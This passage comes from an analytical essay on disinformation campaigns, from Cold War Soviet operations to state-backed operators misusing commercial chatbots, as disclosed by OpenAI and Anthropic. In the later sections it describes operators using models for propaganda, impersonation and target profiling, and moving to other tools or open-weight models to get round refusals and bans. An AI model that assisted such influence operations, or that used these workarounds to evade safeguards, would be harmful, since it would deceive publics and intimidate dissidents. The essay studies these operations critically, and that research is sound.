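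Moscow moved just as fast. The CIA monitored more than 3,000 Soviet-bloc broadcast items a week. Ten days after the news of a successful test, about 5 percent of the bloc's stories concerned the neutron bomb, and a week later 13 percent did, more than any other topic. According to InsideHook's *Inside a ‘$100 Million’ Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago*, CIA analysts had planned to study several propaganda themes but dropped the others because this one dominated the data. Few Dutch or German voters followed Soviet radio, though, and the propaganda could be crude. A Moscow newspaper and one in Uzbekistan attributed almost the same indignant quotation to two different workers.

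The covert side of the campaign had better access to Western audiences. The Churchill Archives Centre's *Spies, Secrets, and Nuclear Fears* draws on notes that the defector Vasili Mitrokhin copied from KGB files, and describes how the KGB coordinated the campaign through active measures. Front organisations, above all the World Peace Council, arranged conferences and protests under their own names. The Dutch Communist Party distributed posters that, by Rid's account, hung on every tenth house in Amsterdam and other cities.

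In September 1977 President Jimmy Carter gave the campaign an opening by announcing that he would not approve production unless the European allies agreed to deploy the weapon. A reluctant European parliament could now block a decision that had been Washington's. The West German government did not want to be the only one on the continent to accept the bomb. The Wilson Center's *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis*, which draws on declassified Dutch, German and American documents, identifies the Netherlands as the weak link in NATO's plans.

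In March 1978 the Dutch defence minister, Roelof Kruisinga, resigned because his government would not condemn the neutron bomb, and parliament then voted against deployment by more than two to one. Ten days later over 40,000 people joined a rally in Amsterdam organised mainly by the Dutch Communist Party. On the same day President Carter told his closest advisers that he would oppose the weapon, and in April he deferred production.

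Rid calls the campaign one of the most successful active measures of the Cold War and links the Dutch events directly to Carter's growing doubts. But it may have had less influence than he suggests. The rally cannot have caused a vote held ten days earlier, and the minister who prompted the vote was a Christian Democrat with no evident tie to Moscow. Still, the campaign had been running for eight months by then, and it may have made opposition to the bomb more popular and less risky for politicians like him. CIA analysts thought its effect was difficult or impossible to measure, because most European opponents genuinely disliked the weapon, but they credited the Soviets with making the neutron bomb a "household scareword".

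On this evidence, the operation probably contributed to Carter's decision, though he might well have reached it anyway. Carter himself caused some of the allies' anger by abandoning the bomb after Chancellor Helmut Schmidt had argued for it against much of his own party. The operation's success was also temporary, because President Ronald Reagan ordered production in 1981, although he kept the warheads in the United States.

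One forgery from the campaign shows how little such documents added, because it was printed only after Carter had deferred the bomb. In June 1978 Belgian newspapers received a letter in which NATO's secretary general, Joseph Luns, appeared to describe a list of journalists who opposed the bomb. NATO publicly called it a fake, but two publications printed it almost two months later without mentioning the denial.

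### The missiles, 1979–83

In the second half of the 1970s, the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a new missile that could reach almost any target in Western Europe. NATO responded in December 1979 with its dual-track decision to offer Moscow negotiations on limits and, if these failed, to station 108 Pershing II missiles and more than 460 cruise missiles in Western Europe from 1983. West Germans would live among the new launchers and would be among the first to die in a war.

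In the protests that followed, about 300,000 people gathered in Bonn on 10 October 1981. Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues write in *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO’s Double-Track Decision, and the Peace Movement* that more than a million people joined rallies, human chains and blockades of missile depots across West Germany in the autumn of 1983.

East German files show that Moscow and East Berlin tried to use the peace movement. The Stasi called this work *Friedenskampf*, or "peacewar", and the joint campaign was code-named MARS. Rid quotes an August 1981 memo by Kurt Gailat, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence work against West German parties. Gailat wanted to strengthen the movement to thwart the deployment planned for 1983, and he proposed recruiting West German officers to criticise rearmament on military grounds.

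The best-documented result was Generals for Peace, a group of about a dozen retired NATO officers who published books and memoranda against the missiles. Their editor, the historian Gerhard Kade, worked secretly with both the Stasi and the KGB, which also paid many of the bills. German prosecutors later confirmed that some of the group's papers came from the Stasi's disinformation department. The operation also gave the generals a platform, but Markus Wolf, who headed East German foreign intelligence, wrote that they acted out of conviction and that most knew nothing of Kade's connections.

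Scholars have long disputed how far this kind of help steered the wider movement. Gerhard Wettig, a German specialist on Soviet foreign policy, stresses Moscow's influence in *Die letzte sowjetische Offensive im Kalten Krieg* ("The last Soviet offensive in the Cold War"), a review of a study based on East German files. He accepts that communists never dominated the protest groups but argues that they shaped the movement at important turning points. In his view, their main achievement was a rule that the groups would act together only on what all of them accepted. The rule let the communists veto anything that embarrassed Moscow. It also pushed aside activists who wanted to work with dissidents in the East, so nearly all the protest was directed at NATO.

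Nehring and Ziemann accept much of Wettig's archival evidence but reject the idea that Moscow directed the movement. Activists were already organising before the dual-track decision. In the mid-1970s villagers in conservative Baden occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, and many people came to the missile issue from that struggle. In 1978 a Protestant group in Württemberg began asking people to pledge to live without the protection of weapons, and by 1983 it had collected about 25,000 pledges. Almost 700 groups supported the Bonn rally of 1981, and only a minority had ties to the West German Communist Party.

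Fear of the missiles did not depend on propaganda either. Nehring and Ziemann cite Wolfgang Altenburg, a West German general who supported the deployment but told a newspaper in 1981 that he often felt sick and depressed about nuclear weapons. Protesters objected for different reasons. Trade unionists complained that the arms race wasted money that poor countries needed. Christian groups rejected violence altogether, and many Greens blamed both blocs. When Petra Kelly, a leader of the Greens, unfurled a banner in East Berlin in May 1983 calling for disarmament in East and West, police confiscated it and sent her back.

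Many activists knew that some of their partners were communists and chose to work with them anyway. Nehring and Ziemann explain this as a deliberate attempt to overcome the Cold War's divisions at home. Wettig replies in *Der Kreml und die Friedensbewegung Anfang der achtziger Jahre* (2012) that the important question is how far the movement let Moscow exploit it, even against its own intentions, and that the activists' motives do not settle that question.

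The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nehring and Ziemann better explain why the movement existed and grew so large, while Wettig plausibly explains why its joint slogans said so little about the SS-20. The Stasi's conduct supports both explanations. Its officers regarded a West Berlin group that wanted nuclear weapons out of both halves of Europe as an enemy and ran operations against it. They would not have needed to if they had controlled the movement, but they clearly cared about preventing criticism of Soviet missiles.

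The argument has become more politically charged since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Conflicting Worldviews*, Schulze Wessel (2024) sees in the late 1970s an early form of the denial of reality that later marked German policy towards Russia. That judgement concerns whether the protesters understood the Soviet Union. It does not settle how much influence Moscow had, because protesters could have misjudged Soviet intentions without any help from the KGB.

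Moscow failed in its main aim. Wettig describes a series of miscalculations by the Kremlin, which expected Schmidt's fall to bring opponents of the missiles to power. Instead, Helmut Kohl, a Christian Democrat who supported the missiles, became chancellor in 1982 and won a solid majority in March 1983, when the peace movement was close to its peak. Soviet leaders then assumed that so much resistance would prevent him from deploying the missiles, but he did deploy them, though the first ones had to be flown in by helicopter. The Dutch government, however, kept postponing its share of the cruise missiles and never had to station them, because a 1987 treaty abolished this class of weapon on both sides.

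Wettig also compares countries to isolate the effect of Soviet help. He says that France and Italy stayed quiet, and that their communist parties had fallen out with Moscow and did not organise or finance the protest. Both countries are imperfect tests of that effect. NATO planned no missiles for France, so the French had less to protest against. Italy was due to receive some, and hundreds of thousands of people marched against them in Rome in October 1983.

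### The Greenland letter, 2019

In August 2019 President Donald Trump confirmed that he was interested in buying Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. Mette Frederiksen, the Danish prime minister, called the discussion absurd, and Trump cancelled a state visit. Many Greenlanders already wanted eventual independence and resented decisions made for them in Copenhagen.

That autumn a letter appeared online in the name of Ane Lone Bagger, Greenland's foreign minister. It was addressed to Tom Cotton, an American senator who had publicly supported buying Greenland. The letter gave the impression that Greenland's government was preparing a vote on independence and seeking American help. Bagger denied writing it. Danish newspapers and broadcasters reported on it mainly as a forgery, and neither the Danish nor the American government changed its policy.

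Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, linked the letter to Secondary Infektion, an operation that specialised in forged documents. The operators posted more than 2,500 items on over 300 websites and platforms between 2014 and 2020, often from accounts they used once and abandoned. This protected them from discovery but left them with no followers, and hardly anyone read most of the posts. In 2022 Denmark's security service judged it highly likely that Russian agents had made the letter to cause confusion and possibly conflict between Denmark, Greenland and the United States. No open archive shows who ordered the letter or what its makers reported afterwards.

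The operation's one clear breakthrough involved genuine documents. In October 2019, an account that investigators later tied to Secondary Infektion posted leaked British papers about trade talks with the United States. They attracted little notice until weeks later, when Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, held them up at a press conference during the general election campaign. Nobody of comparable standing took up the Greenland letter. The dispute over the island resumed in 2025 because Trump himself renewed his demand for it.

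### Why both sides overstated success

Most judgements about whether these campaigns worked come from people with a stake in the answer. Propaganda officers had to justify their budgets to superiors who could not easily check the results. The Soviet government decorated its ambassador to The Hague for the neutron bomb campaign. In April 1982 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, made active measures a duty for every foreign intelligence officer, as Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside the disinformation forever war* recounts. That order gave officers a strong incentive to report local protests as their own work.

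Vadim Leonov, a KGB officer whom the Netherlands expelled in 1981, boasted to a Dutch newspaper that if Moscow wanted 50,000 demonstrators in the Netherlands, a message through his channels would be enough. Rid's evidence gives reason to doubt him. In 1980 the KGB sent British politicians and newspapers a 125-page booklet of supposed American war plans, most of them authentic. The journalist Duncan Campbell identified the KGB as the source, and the booklet received only limited press attention. If the KGB could not get more coverage for a largely authentic leak, it could hardly have summoned crowds at will.

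Reports of activity are more reliable, but they do not measure success. The KGB reportedly funded or sponsored 4,865 news articles, 70 books and 3,000 conferences or exhibitions in 1981. The CIA's figure of $100 million for the Soviet campaign against the neutron bomb was its estimate of what a comparable operation would cost the United States. It did not come from Soviet accounts, and a former Soviet diplomat told InsideHook that he doubted it.

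Target governments also had a reason to exaggerate foreign influence, because ministers did not have to answer a protest they could blame on foreigners. Adenauer benefited from blaming communists for the swastikas, though he turned out to be partly right. During the missile dispute, Barron's *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'* presented the Western peace campaign as largely a Soviet creation. Rid describes two FBI agents who visited the American writer Alan Wolfe, whom Soviet officials had cultivated. When Wolfe asked one of them whether he believed Barron's reporting, the agent said that he most definitely did. Rid considers the CIA's assessments more trustworthy than the KGB's because the CIA did not have to justify the campaign's cost. That reasoning is sound but incomplete, since an agency responsible for countering a threat also benefits when the threat looks large.

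The surviving files also introduce bias. The KGB's archives remain closed, and Stasi officers destroyed most of their papers on disinformation, so historians work from what is left in Berlin, Bulgarian copies and the memoirs of retired spies. These sources document plans, payments and slogans well, but they contain almost nothing about what a Dutch member of parliament would have done if nobody had campaigned. A researcher who reads mainly the operators' files will tend to see the operators' influence everywhere, and Nehring and Ziemann criticize Wettig for this. Activists' papers can create the opposite bias, because they won't record a subsidy the activist didn't know about.

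Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Wolf admitted that his generals were sincere, although claiming to have deceived them would have made him look cleverer. Wettig, who emphasises Soviet influence, concedes that communists did not control the movement. The CIA warned Congress about a campaign but admitted that it could not measure the campaign's effect.

### What the successes had in common

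| Campaign | Core of the story | Local carriers | State of the decision | Result for the alliance | Likely share of the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katyn, 1943 | True | The Polish government in exile | Stalin was already preparing to drop the London Poles | Polish-Soviet relations ended; the wider alliance held | Timing and pretext |
| Swastika wave, 1959–60 | Plausible, given real antisemitism | Neo-Nazis and imitators | The allies had settled on rearming West Germany | No lasting change | Some incidents, number unknown |
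| Neutron bomb, 1977–78 | A real weapon and reasonable fears | Dutch communists, Christian Democrats, German Social Democrats | Open: Carter had doubts and was waiting for the allies | Deferral, and anger in Bonn | A contribution nobody can measure |
| NATO missiles, 1979–83 | Reasonable fears, with Soviet missiles left out | Churches, unions, Greens, communists | NATO had decided in 1979; Kohl's election win confirmed it | Deployment, with a Dutch delay | Some joint slogans; little of the movement's size |
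| Greenland letter, 2019 | A forgery about a real quarrel | None of any standing | No government was about to act on it | None visible | None visible |

The Katyn and neutron bomb campaigns each had a central claim that opponents could not refute. Bittman, who spent years producing disinformation, told Rid that a successful operation must "at least partially respond to reality, or at least accepted views". Both campaigns also gained credibility that Goebbels and the KGB could not have created themselves, because people whom the audience had reason to trust took up the issue. Sikorski's government demanded an inquiry into Katyn for its own reasons, and a Dutch minister resigned over the neutron bomb.

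The missile campaign had more of both advantages and still failed. The clearest difference is how committed each target already was. In April 1943 Stalin had little left to lose by abandoning the London Poles. In March 1978 Carter had not committed himself and had made his choice depend on allies who were also hesitating. But by 1983 NATO had staked its credibility on the missiles for four years, and Kohl had just won an election while supporting them. Crawford's theory predicts this pattern, since he expects a divider to do best by reinforcing a position the target already holds.

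Many other pressures can also affect a close decision, and we cannot use five famous cases to separate their effects from the campaign's. The five are also not a random sample. Bittman estimated that there were more than ten thousand disinformation operations during the Cold War. Most left no trace that historians would notice. The Stasi's most consequential operation may have been one of the least visible. In April 1972 it secretly engineered the outcome of a no-confidence vote in the West German parliament, which kept Chancellor Willy Brandt in office. The operation needed no public audience, and Rid treats it as one of the most spectacular on record.

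Poor language hampered some earlier forgers. In 1960 the KGB sent African diplomats in New York a racist leaflet in the name of the Ku Klux Klan. The leaflet threatened that people would be "tanned and feathered" instead of "tarred and feathered", a mistake that helped make the FBI suspicious. In 1981, fake telegrams about Swedish neutrality were in such bad English that investigators suspected foreign authors. A language model would correct such errors in seconds. But the campaigns over Katyn and the neutron bomb did not depend on how well a forger wrote. Berlin announced the Katyn graves openly, and in the Netherlands native speakers with their own party, posters and meeting halls argued against the bomb.

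## What AI companies found in the accounts they banned

AI companies can read part of an influence operation's paperwork while the operation is still running, because some operators type their plans, drafts and reports to superiors into commercial chatbots. Historians waited decades to read the files on the neutron bomb and the missiles. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published such cases since early 2024, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has done so since 2025. These disclosures give outsiders the closest view they have of how state-backed operators use generative AI, but each company chooses which cases to publish.

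### How a company investigates

An investigation usually starts with an account that seems to be breaking the company's rules. Investigators read what the user typed and uploaded, and look for clues to the user's identity. OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, so operators there connect through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, but their language, working hours and instructions often still reveal where they are.

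The investigators then search the web for the text the model produced. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account, probably in Russia, whose user wrote articles for African news websites. One article appeared in Ghana with a garbled sentence because someone had removed the dashes from ChatGPT's version, probably to hide that a machine had written it.

Finally, the investigators count followers, views and replies, check whether journalists or politicians took up the material, and rate the operation on Nimmo's six-step Breakout Scale. Nimmo was investigating such cases for OpenAI by 2024 (Michigan Public, 2024), so the company rates operations on a scale that one of its own investigators designed. Anthropic uses the same scale.

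An AI company knows exactly what its model wrote for a banned account. It knows less about what the account's operators posted, because it can find only posts that are public and still online. It does not measure whether those posts changed readers' minds.

### A plan against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help in discrediting Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The plan that OpenAI describes had six parts:

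- spread negative comments about her;
- attack her position on immigration, partly by emailing complaints to Japanese politicians in the names of invented foreign residents;
- stir up discontent about the cost of living;
- accuse her of far-right leanings;
- direct anger at American tariffs, and so away from China;
- post favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

The part of the plan about tariffs came closest to a wedge strategy, because tariffs are a dispute between Japan and its main ally, while immigration and living costs are domestic disputes.

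ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report covered every part of the plan except Inner Mongolia. It also listed hashtags, including a rare one meaning "right-wing symbiont" that OpenAI used to search for the campaign's public posts. Investigators found the hashtag on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site. The posts included memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right friends and the harm that American tariffs did to Japanese farmers.

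Hardly anyone saw the posts. Most of those on X and Pixiv had no engagement, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. In November the operators seem to have replaced the hashtag with a version in more natural Japanese, but by the end of the month no YouTube video using either version had more than four views.

The refusal probably hindered the operators little. None of the posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models, but one Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so someone had access to another AI tool.

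Two gaps in the evidence make the campaign's effect harder to judge. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days, so the surviving posts are an incomplete record. The emails to politicians would not appear in a search of social media, and OpenAI does not report whether anyone sent them. Reflexive control theory suggests that the emails were the part of the plan most likely to work, because they targeted officials' beliefs about the public.

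The same user edited reports on a much larger programme of "cyber special operations", as the reports called it. One report mentioned 300 operators in a single province and similar teams in other provinces. Another gave a total of more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of these posts, or less than 0.3 percent, had drawn more than 300 shares or comments, and some of the sharing may have come from the operation's own accounts. The programme probably did the most harm to individual Chinese dissidents. Operators circulated a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for one of them, Jie Lijian. According to the user, other operators posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a critic in the United States.

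### Power prices and tariffs

The campaign that OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon" took up a grievance that many Americans share. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments among its clients. The operators asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips arguing that AI data centres were driving up household electricity bills. They based some of the material on a regional newspaper's reporting about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power stations in advance to be available at times of peak demand. Inauthentic accounts on X posted this material next to links to genuine news stories.

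The operators posed as Americans from a variety of backgrounds, but the worry about bills was real and the articles they linked to were legitimate. A fact-checker would have had little to correct, as with the *People's Daily* article on Okinawa. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own activity, though it did not give the campaign a separate category on the Breakout Scale.

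"Tech and Tariffs", the other campaign in the June report, targeted alliances more directly. Its operators used terms typical of China's public security system, although OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. They generated posts accusing America of betraying its allies by valuing profit over loyalty, and they asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but not Xi Jinping. Besides English, they requested content in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. One X account that posted their work also shared an earlier Chinese operation's images attacking the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos. OpenAI rated the campaign at Category 1 because it stayed on one platform and most of its posts drew little or no visible engagement.

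The American tariffs would have strained relations with Italy and Japan even if nobody in China had posted about them. The operators offered these countries no relief from the tariffs and no replacement for American protection, so Crawford's theory predicts that their posts would achieve very little. The low engagement fits that prediction but does not test it properly, since a message that hardly anyone sees would fail under any theory.

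Domestic actors as well as foreign states use AI to exploit arguments about electricity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Kenyan user who had Claude write tweets in batches of exactly 50. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a planned rise in power tariffs, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The user followed the same routine to advertise retail brands. Anthropic found no sign of government involvement and rated the activity at Category 1. It also concluded that the tweets had failed to reach or influence any real people, although a low rating can't establish that.

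### Seven posts from one prompt

The best evidence on why some AI-written posts spread and others don't comes from Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. A ChatGPT user linked to the network generated seven English-language posts with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Their view counts ranged from 57 to over 150,000.

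The same model wrote all the posts in response to the same request, so the quality of the writing probably varied little. The account with the most-viewed post had more than 600,000 followers, and the account with the least-viewed post had 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts were more likely than AI authorship to explain the difference in views.

The follower and view counts support this, but follower count doesn't explain the whole difference in views. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, but its post got about 2,600 times as many views. It drew roughly one view for every four followers, compared with one for every 14 or 15 on the smaller account. More active followers, X's recommendation system or the wording of the post may also have contributed, but six posts are too few to separate these causes. The comparison shows that access to a language model doesn't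 make up for lacking an audience, but it doesn't show that AI writes as well as a human propagandist, because it included no human-written posts.

Nimmo had made the same point two years earlier. He told Michigan Public that AI could help operators produce more content and translate it, but that it did not solve their main problem, which was getting content in front of people in a credible way.

Rybar's price list suggests that its staff understood this. One of them asked ChatGPT to translate and edit proposals for covert political campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. The services on offer included paid articles in French-language media, networks of accounts to amplify them, local agents and large public events, none of which a chatbot can provide. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals, and it rated the operation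 at the top of Category 3 because it spread widely across social media.

### Borrowed names

Some operators without a following borrow other people's credibility. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community with an address in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. According to *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the website also listed at least three of the think tank's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

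The institute's main product was an index that supposedly measured the sovereignty of states and presented Russia favourably. In its reports, the institute used the idea of sovereignty to attack Western alliances. It told Germans in one report that they needed "real military sovereignty, not dependence on American bases", and in another it called Slovakia and Italy hostages of the European Union. German critics of NATO have made similar arguments about American bases for decades, so here too the operators were adding to an existing debate.

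ChatGPT contributed very little to the institute itself. Operators in Russia used it mainly to write social media posts promoting the website. OpenAI's investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked on the site were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Other pages seemed to be machine translations from a Slavic language. One referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently because nobody had noticed that *svetofor*, the Russian word for traffic light, was left untranslated. Germans call this alliance of parties the traffic-light coalition. The KGB's "tanned and feathered" leaflet of 1960 contained the same sort of mistake. Operators with access to a language model can still make such errors if they don't use it to check their work.

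Posts about the institute typically got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category 3.

A front organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, achieved much wider publicity. OpenAI disclosed it in October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, along with an Iranian campaign. The centre presented itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's ties with India. Russian operators appear to have controlled it through an invented director, "Mia Clark". Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre hired local people who did its research without knowing that they were working for a Russian operation.

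These employees, not AI, produced most of the centre's original content. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material, but Antoniuk notes that they also used ChatGPT to help produce fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings.

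Some of the fakes spread. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a false claim that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine, and a fabricated recording of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. In May 2026, during protests against the Bolivian government, the government had to deny a claim, made in a fake recording of a water company employee, that the authorities were about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water supply to La Paz.

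OpenAI rated the operation at Category 5 (amplification by high-profile individuals), the first it had disrupted at that level. Johnson attributes the rating to the fact-checks and official denials that the claims provoked. A minister who denies a rumour brings it to more people but also tells them it is false. The rating therefore shows that the claims became too prominent for officials to ignore, but not that Bolivians believed the recording, that Ecuadorians thought worse of Ukraine or that any government changed its policy.

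It remains only partly clear who ran this operation. OpenAI named no government agency but pointed to a possible link with Politology, an organisation reported to have taken over influence work from the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's network. Part of the evidence was that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They may have worked for Politology, but they could also have been looking up a competitor. Huo (2026) points out in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the disclosure still shed light on campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

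Other operators have approached real editors under the names of invented journalists. The Iranian campaign used at least seven such names to place nearly 100 articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but few readers reacted to the stories. The African articles from the Russian account appeared under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline and no credible evidence that he exists. The user behind them also asked for content about court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya, where foreign troops are a source of grievance much as they are in Okinawa.

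### Small, chosen audiences

Some operators need to reach only a few influential people. Anthropic linked one Claude account with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, whose conduct in Sudan's civil war UN experts had criticised. The user ran about 300 inauthentic accounts and copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation to publish human rights reports written for a state. Claude also helped write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and profiles of 18 members of the European Parliament. Anthropic could not confirm that anyone gave the testimony or that the material reached its intended audience. It rated the operation Category 3 based on its social media activity, which was probably the least important part.

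In another case, people linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that AI was involved. The operation also analysed almost 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Anthropic classed the operation as Category 2.

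These operations used AI in a way that would have been expensive for the KGB to match. A human agent can imitate one friend convincingly, but could not easily absorb thousands of that friend's posts and then keep up conversations with many of the friend's contacts at once. Whether the conversations changed anyone's views is unknown, and the Breakout Scale was not designed to detect such changes.

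### Reading the ratings

Set side by side, the cases show how loosely the ratings match the size of an audience.

| Operation | Main use of the model | Category | Evidence of an audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi | Editing status reports, after a refusal to plan | None given | At most four views for any YouTube video found |
| Tech and Tariffs | Comments and cartoons | 1 | Little or no engagement |
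| Kenyan power tariffs | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 | Fake accounts and local influencers only |
| Iranian opposition network | Impersonation and conversation | 2 | Unknown |
| UAE campaign | Reports, testimony and profiles | 3 | Unknown |
| Burke Institute | Posts promoting a website | Low 3 | Few views; Telegram channels of 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
| Rybar | Posts and comments | High 3 | Over 150,000 views for one post |
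| "Manuel Godsin" | Long articles | Low 4 | 53 articles; a Facebook page with 3,000 followers |
| Iranian fake journalists | Editing and pitching articles | 4 | Nearly 100 articles, few reactions |
| Social Research Center | Internal reports and some fakes | 5 | Fact-checks and official denials |

Rybar had by far the largest measured following, but it ranks below an invented academic whose Facebook pages had few followers, because news websites published the academic's articles. OpenAI also gave a low Category 4 rating to a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. The campaign's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites apparently ran some of its articles.

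OpenAI's highest ratings rose from 2 at most in May 2024 to several at 4 and one at 5 by October 2026. Better AI may not explain the rise, because the operations at the top of the table succeeded through methods that Department D would have recognised, such as front organisations, planted articles and people who did not know whom they were working for. In a passage that Antoniuk quotes, OpenAI said the October cases closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The rise could also reflect a change in which operations OpenAI catches. According to Johnson, few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks get beyond 1 or 2.

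The disclosures therefore support the claim that AI makes operations easier to run. Operators used it to translate, edit, write code, produce comments in bulk and, surprisingly often, report to their managers. The disclosures give little reason to think that AI widened an operation's audience, and they do not measure persuasion. DiResta (2026) observes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that whether such campaigns influence public opinion at all remains in question.

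### What the companies miss

Each company sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that operators increasingly combine models from different companies. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. Whoever wrote the "Godsin" articles moved images between ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. In both cases, OpenAI had to infer what happened outside its own models.

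Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a bigger gap, because their developers cannot see how people use them. The Chinese user's reports said that teams in one province had experimented with two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, but the claim is plausible and the models are free. Banning an account may also push its owner to use open-weight models. Anthropic has seen actors switch to open-source models when its safeguards caused them too much trouble, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

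The published cases are a biased sample that overrepresents operators careless enough to paste internal reports into an American chatbot. Disciplined operators who run a model on their own computers will be missing, so the disclosures probably understate how widely states use AI for this work. The disclosures may also make the typical case look more advanced than it is, since Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel activity. Companies often rely on each other for leads, so an operation that nobody else has noticed is more likely to go undiscovered. OpenAI's investigation of the African articles began with a lead from Meta, which banned the Facebook pages involved, and Anthropic found the Kenyan account after a tip from OpenAI. Nobody can therefore use the disclosures to calculate what share of influence operations use AI or how well the average one performs.

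Operators' reports to their superiors, like the boasts of KGB officers, may exaggerate their success. The Chinese user claimed that harassment had led some dissidents to post less or give up entirely. OpenAI found that X had indeed restricted the account of one target, Hui Bo, but that he and two other targets were still active at the end of November 2025. The count of 50,000 posts with fewer than 150 modest successes is easier to believe, because it does not make the people who compiled it look good.

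### OpenAI's own stake

OpenAI was a target of one of the networks it described. From late 2025, inauthentic accounts on X claimed that their ChatGPT data had been stolen and their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI called the claims entirely false and judged that the accounts probably belonged to the "Tech and Tariffs" network, because they repeatedly interacted with that network and amplified its posts. OpenAI found no sign that the claims had spread beyond X or that any real account with a large following had repeated them.

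OpenAI also has an interest in the argument about data centres, because it needs them to train and run its models. Its June report calls them a foundation of American technological leadership. A report that China is covertly campaigning against data centres could make residents who complain about their electricity bills look like dupes of Beijing, though OpenAI did acknowledge that the debate was legitimate and the concerns already existed.

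OpenAI's finding that the campaign drew little attention is more credible than its account of why the campaign mattered. A company that wanted to discredit opponents of data centres would have gained more by reporting a large audience. OpenAI instead stressed what the campaign revealed about Beijing's intentions, but its evidence for this is weaker. The people behind "Data Center Bandwagon" were probably contractors for provincial clients, so their choice of subject may not reflect national strategy. OpenAI also argued that the attacks on it served Chinese industrial policy, noting that they followed a Communist Party meeting that made AI a priority, but that timing could be a coincidence. Stronger evidence is that in 2022 outside investigators had already caught Chinese accounts attacking Western companies in rare earths, another industry Beijing considered strategic.

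Outsiders can check some of what OpenAI publishes. X had suspended accounts involved in the ChatGPT rumours independently of OpenAI's findings, and anyone can compare the Burke Institute's articles with the originals. But only OpenAI holds the prompts, so the public has to rely on the company's account of what the operators asked and which requests its models refused.

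## Propaganda networks on the open web: output, cost and reach

Researchers outside the AI companies cannot read an operator's prompts, but they can collect what a network publishes and sometimes find out who saw it. The most thorough audience study covers a campaign that predates generative AI. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with close government links, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans.

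### Who saw the Russian posts in 2016

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked survey responses to the respondents' Twitter feeds. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,496 American Twitter users several times between April 2016 and the eve of the election, and asked them afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected about 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and searched them for posts by accounts that Twitter had identified as part of foreign campaigns.

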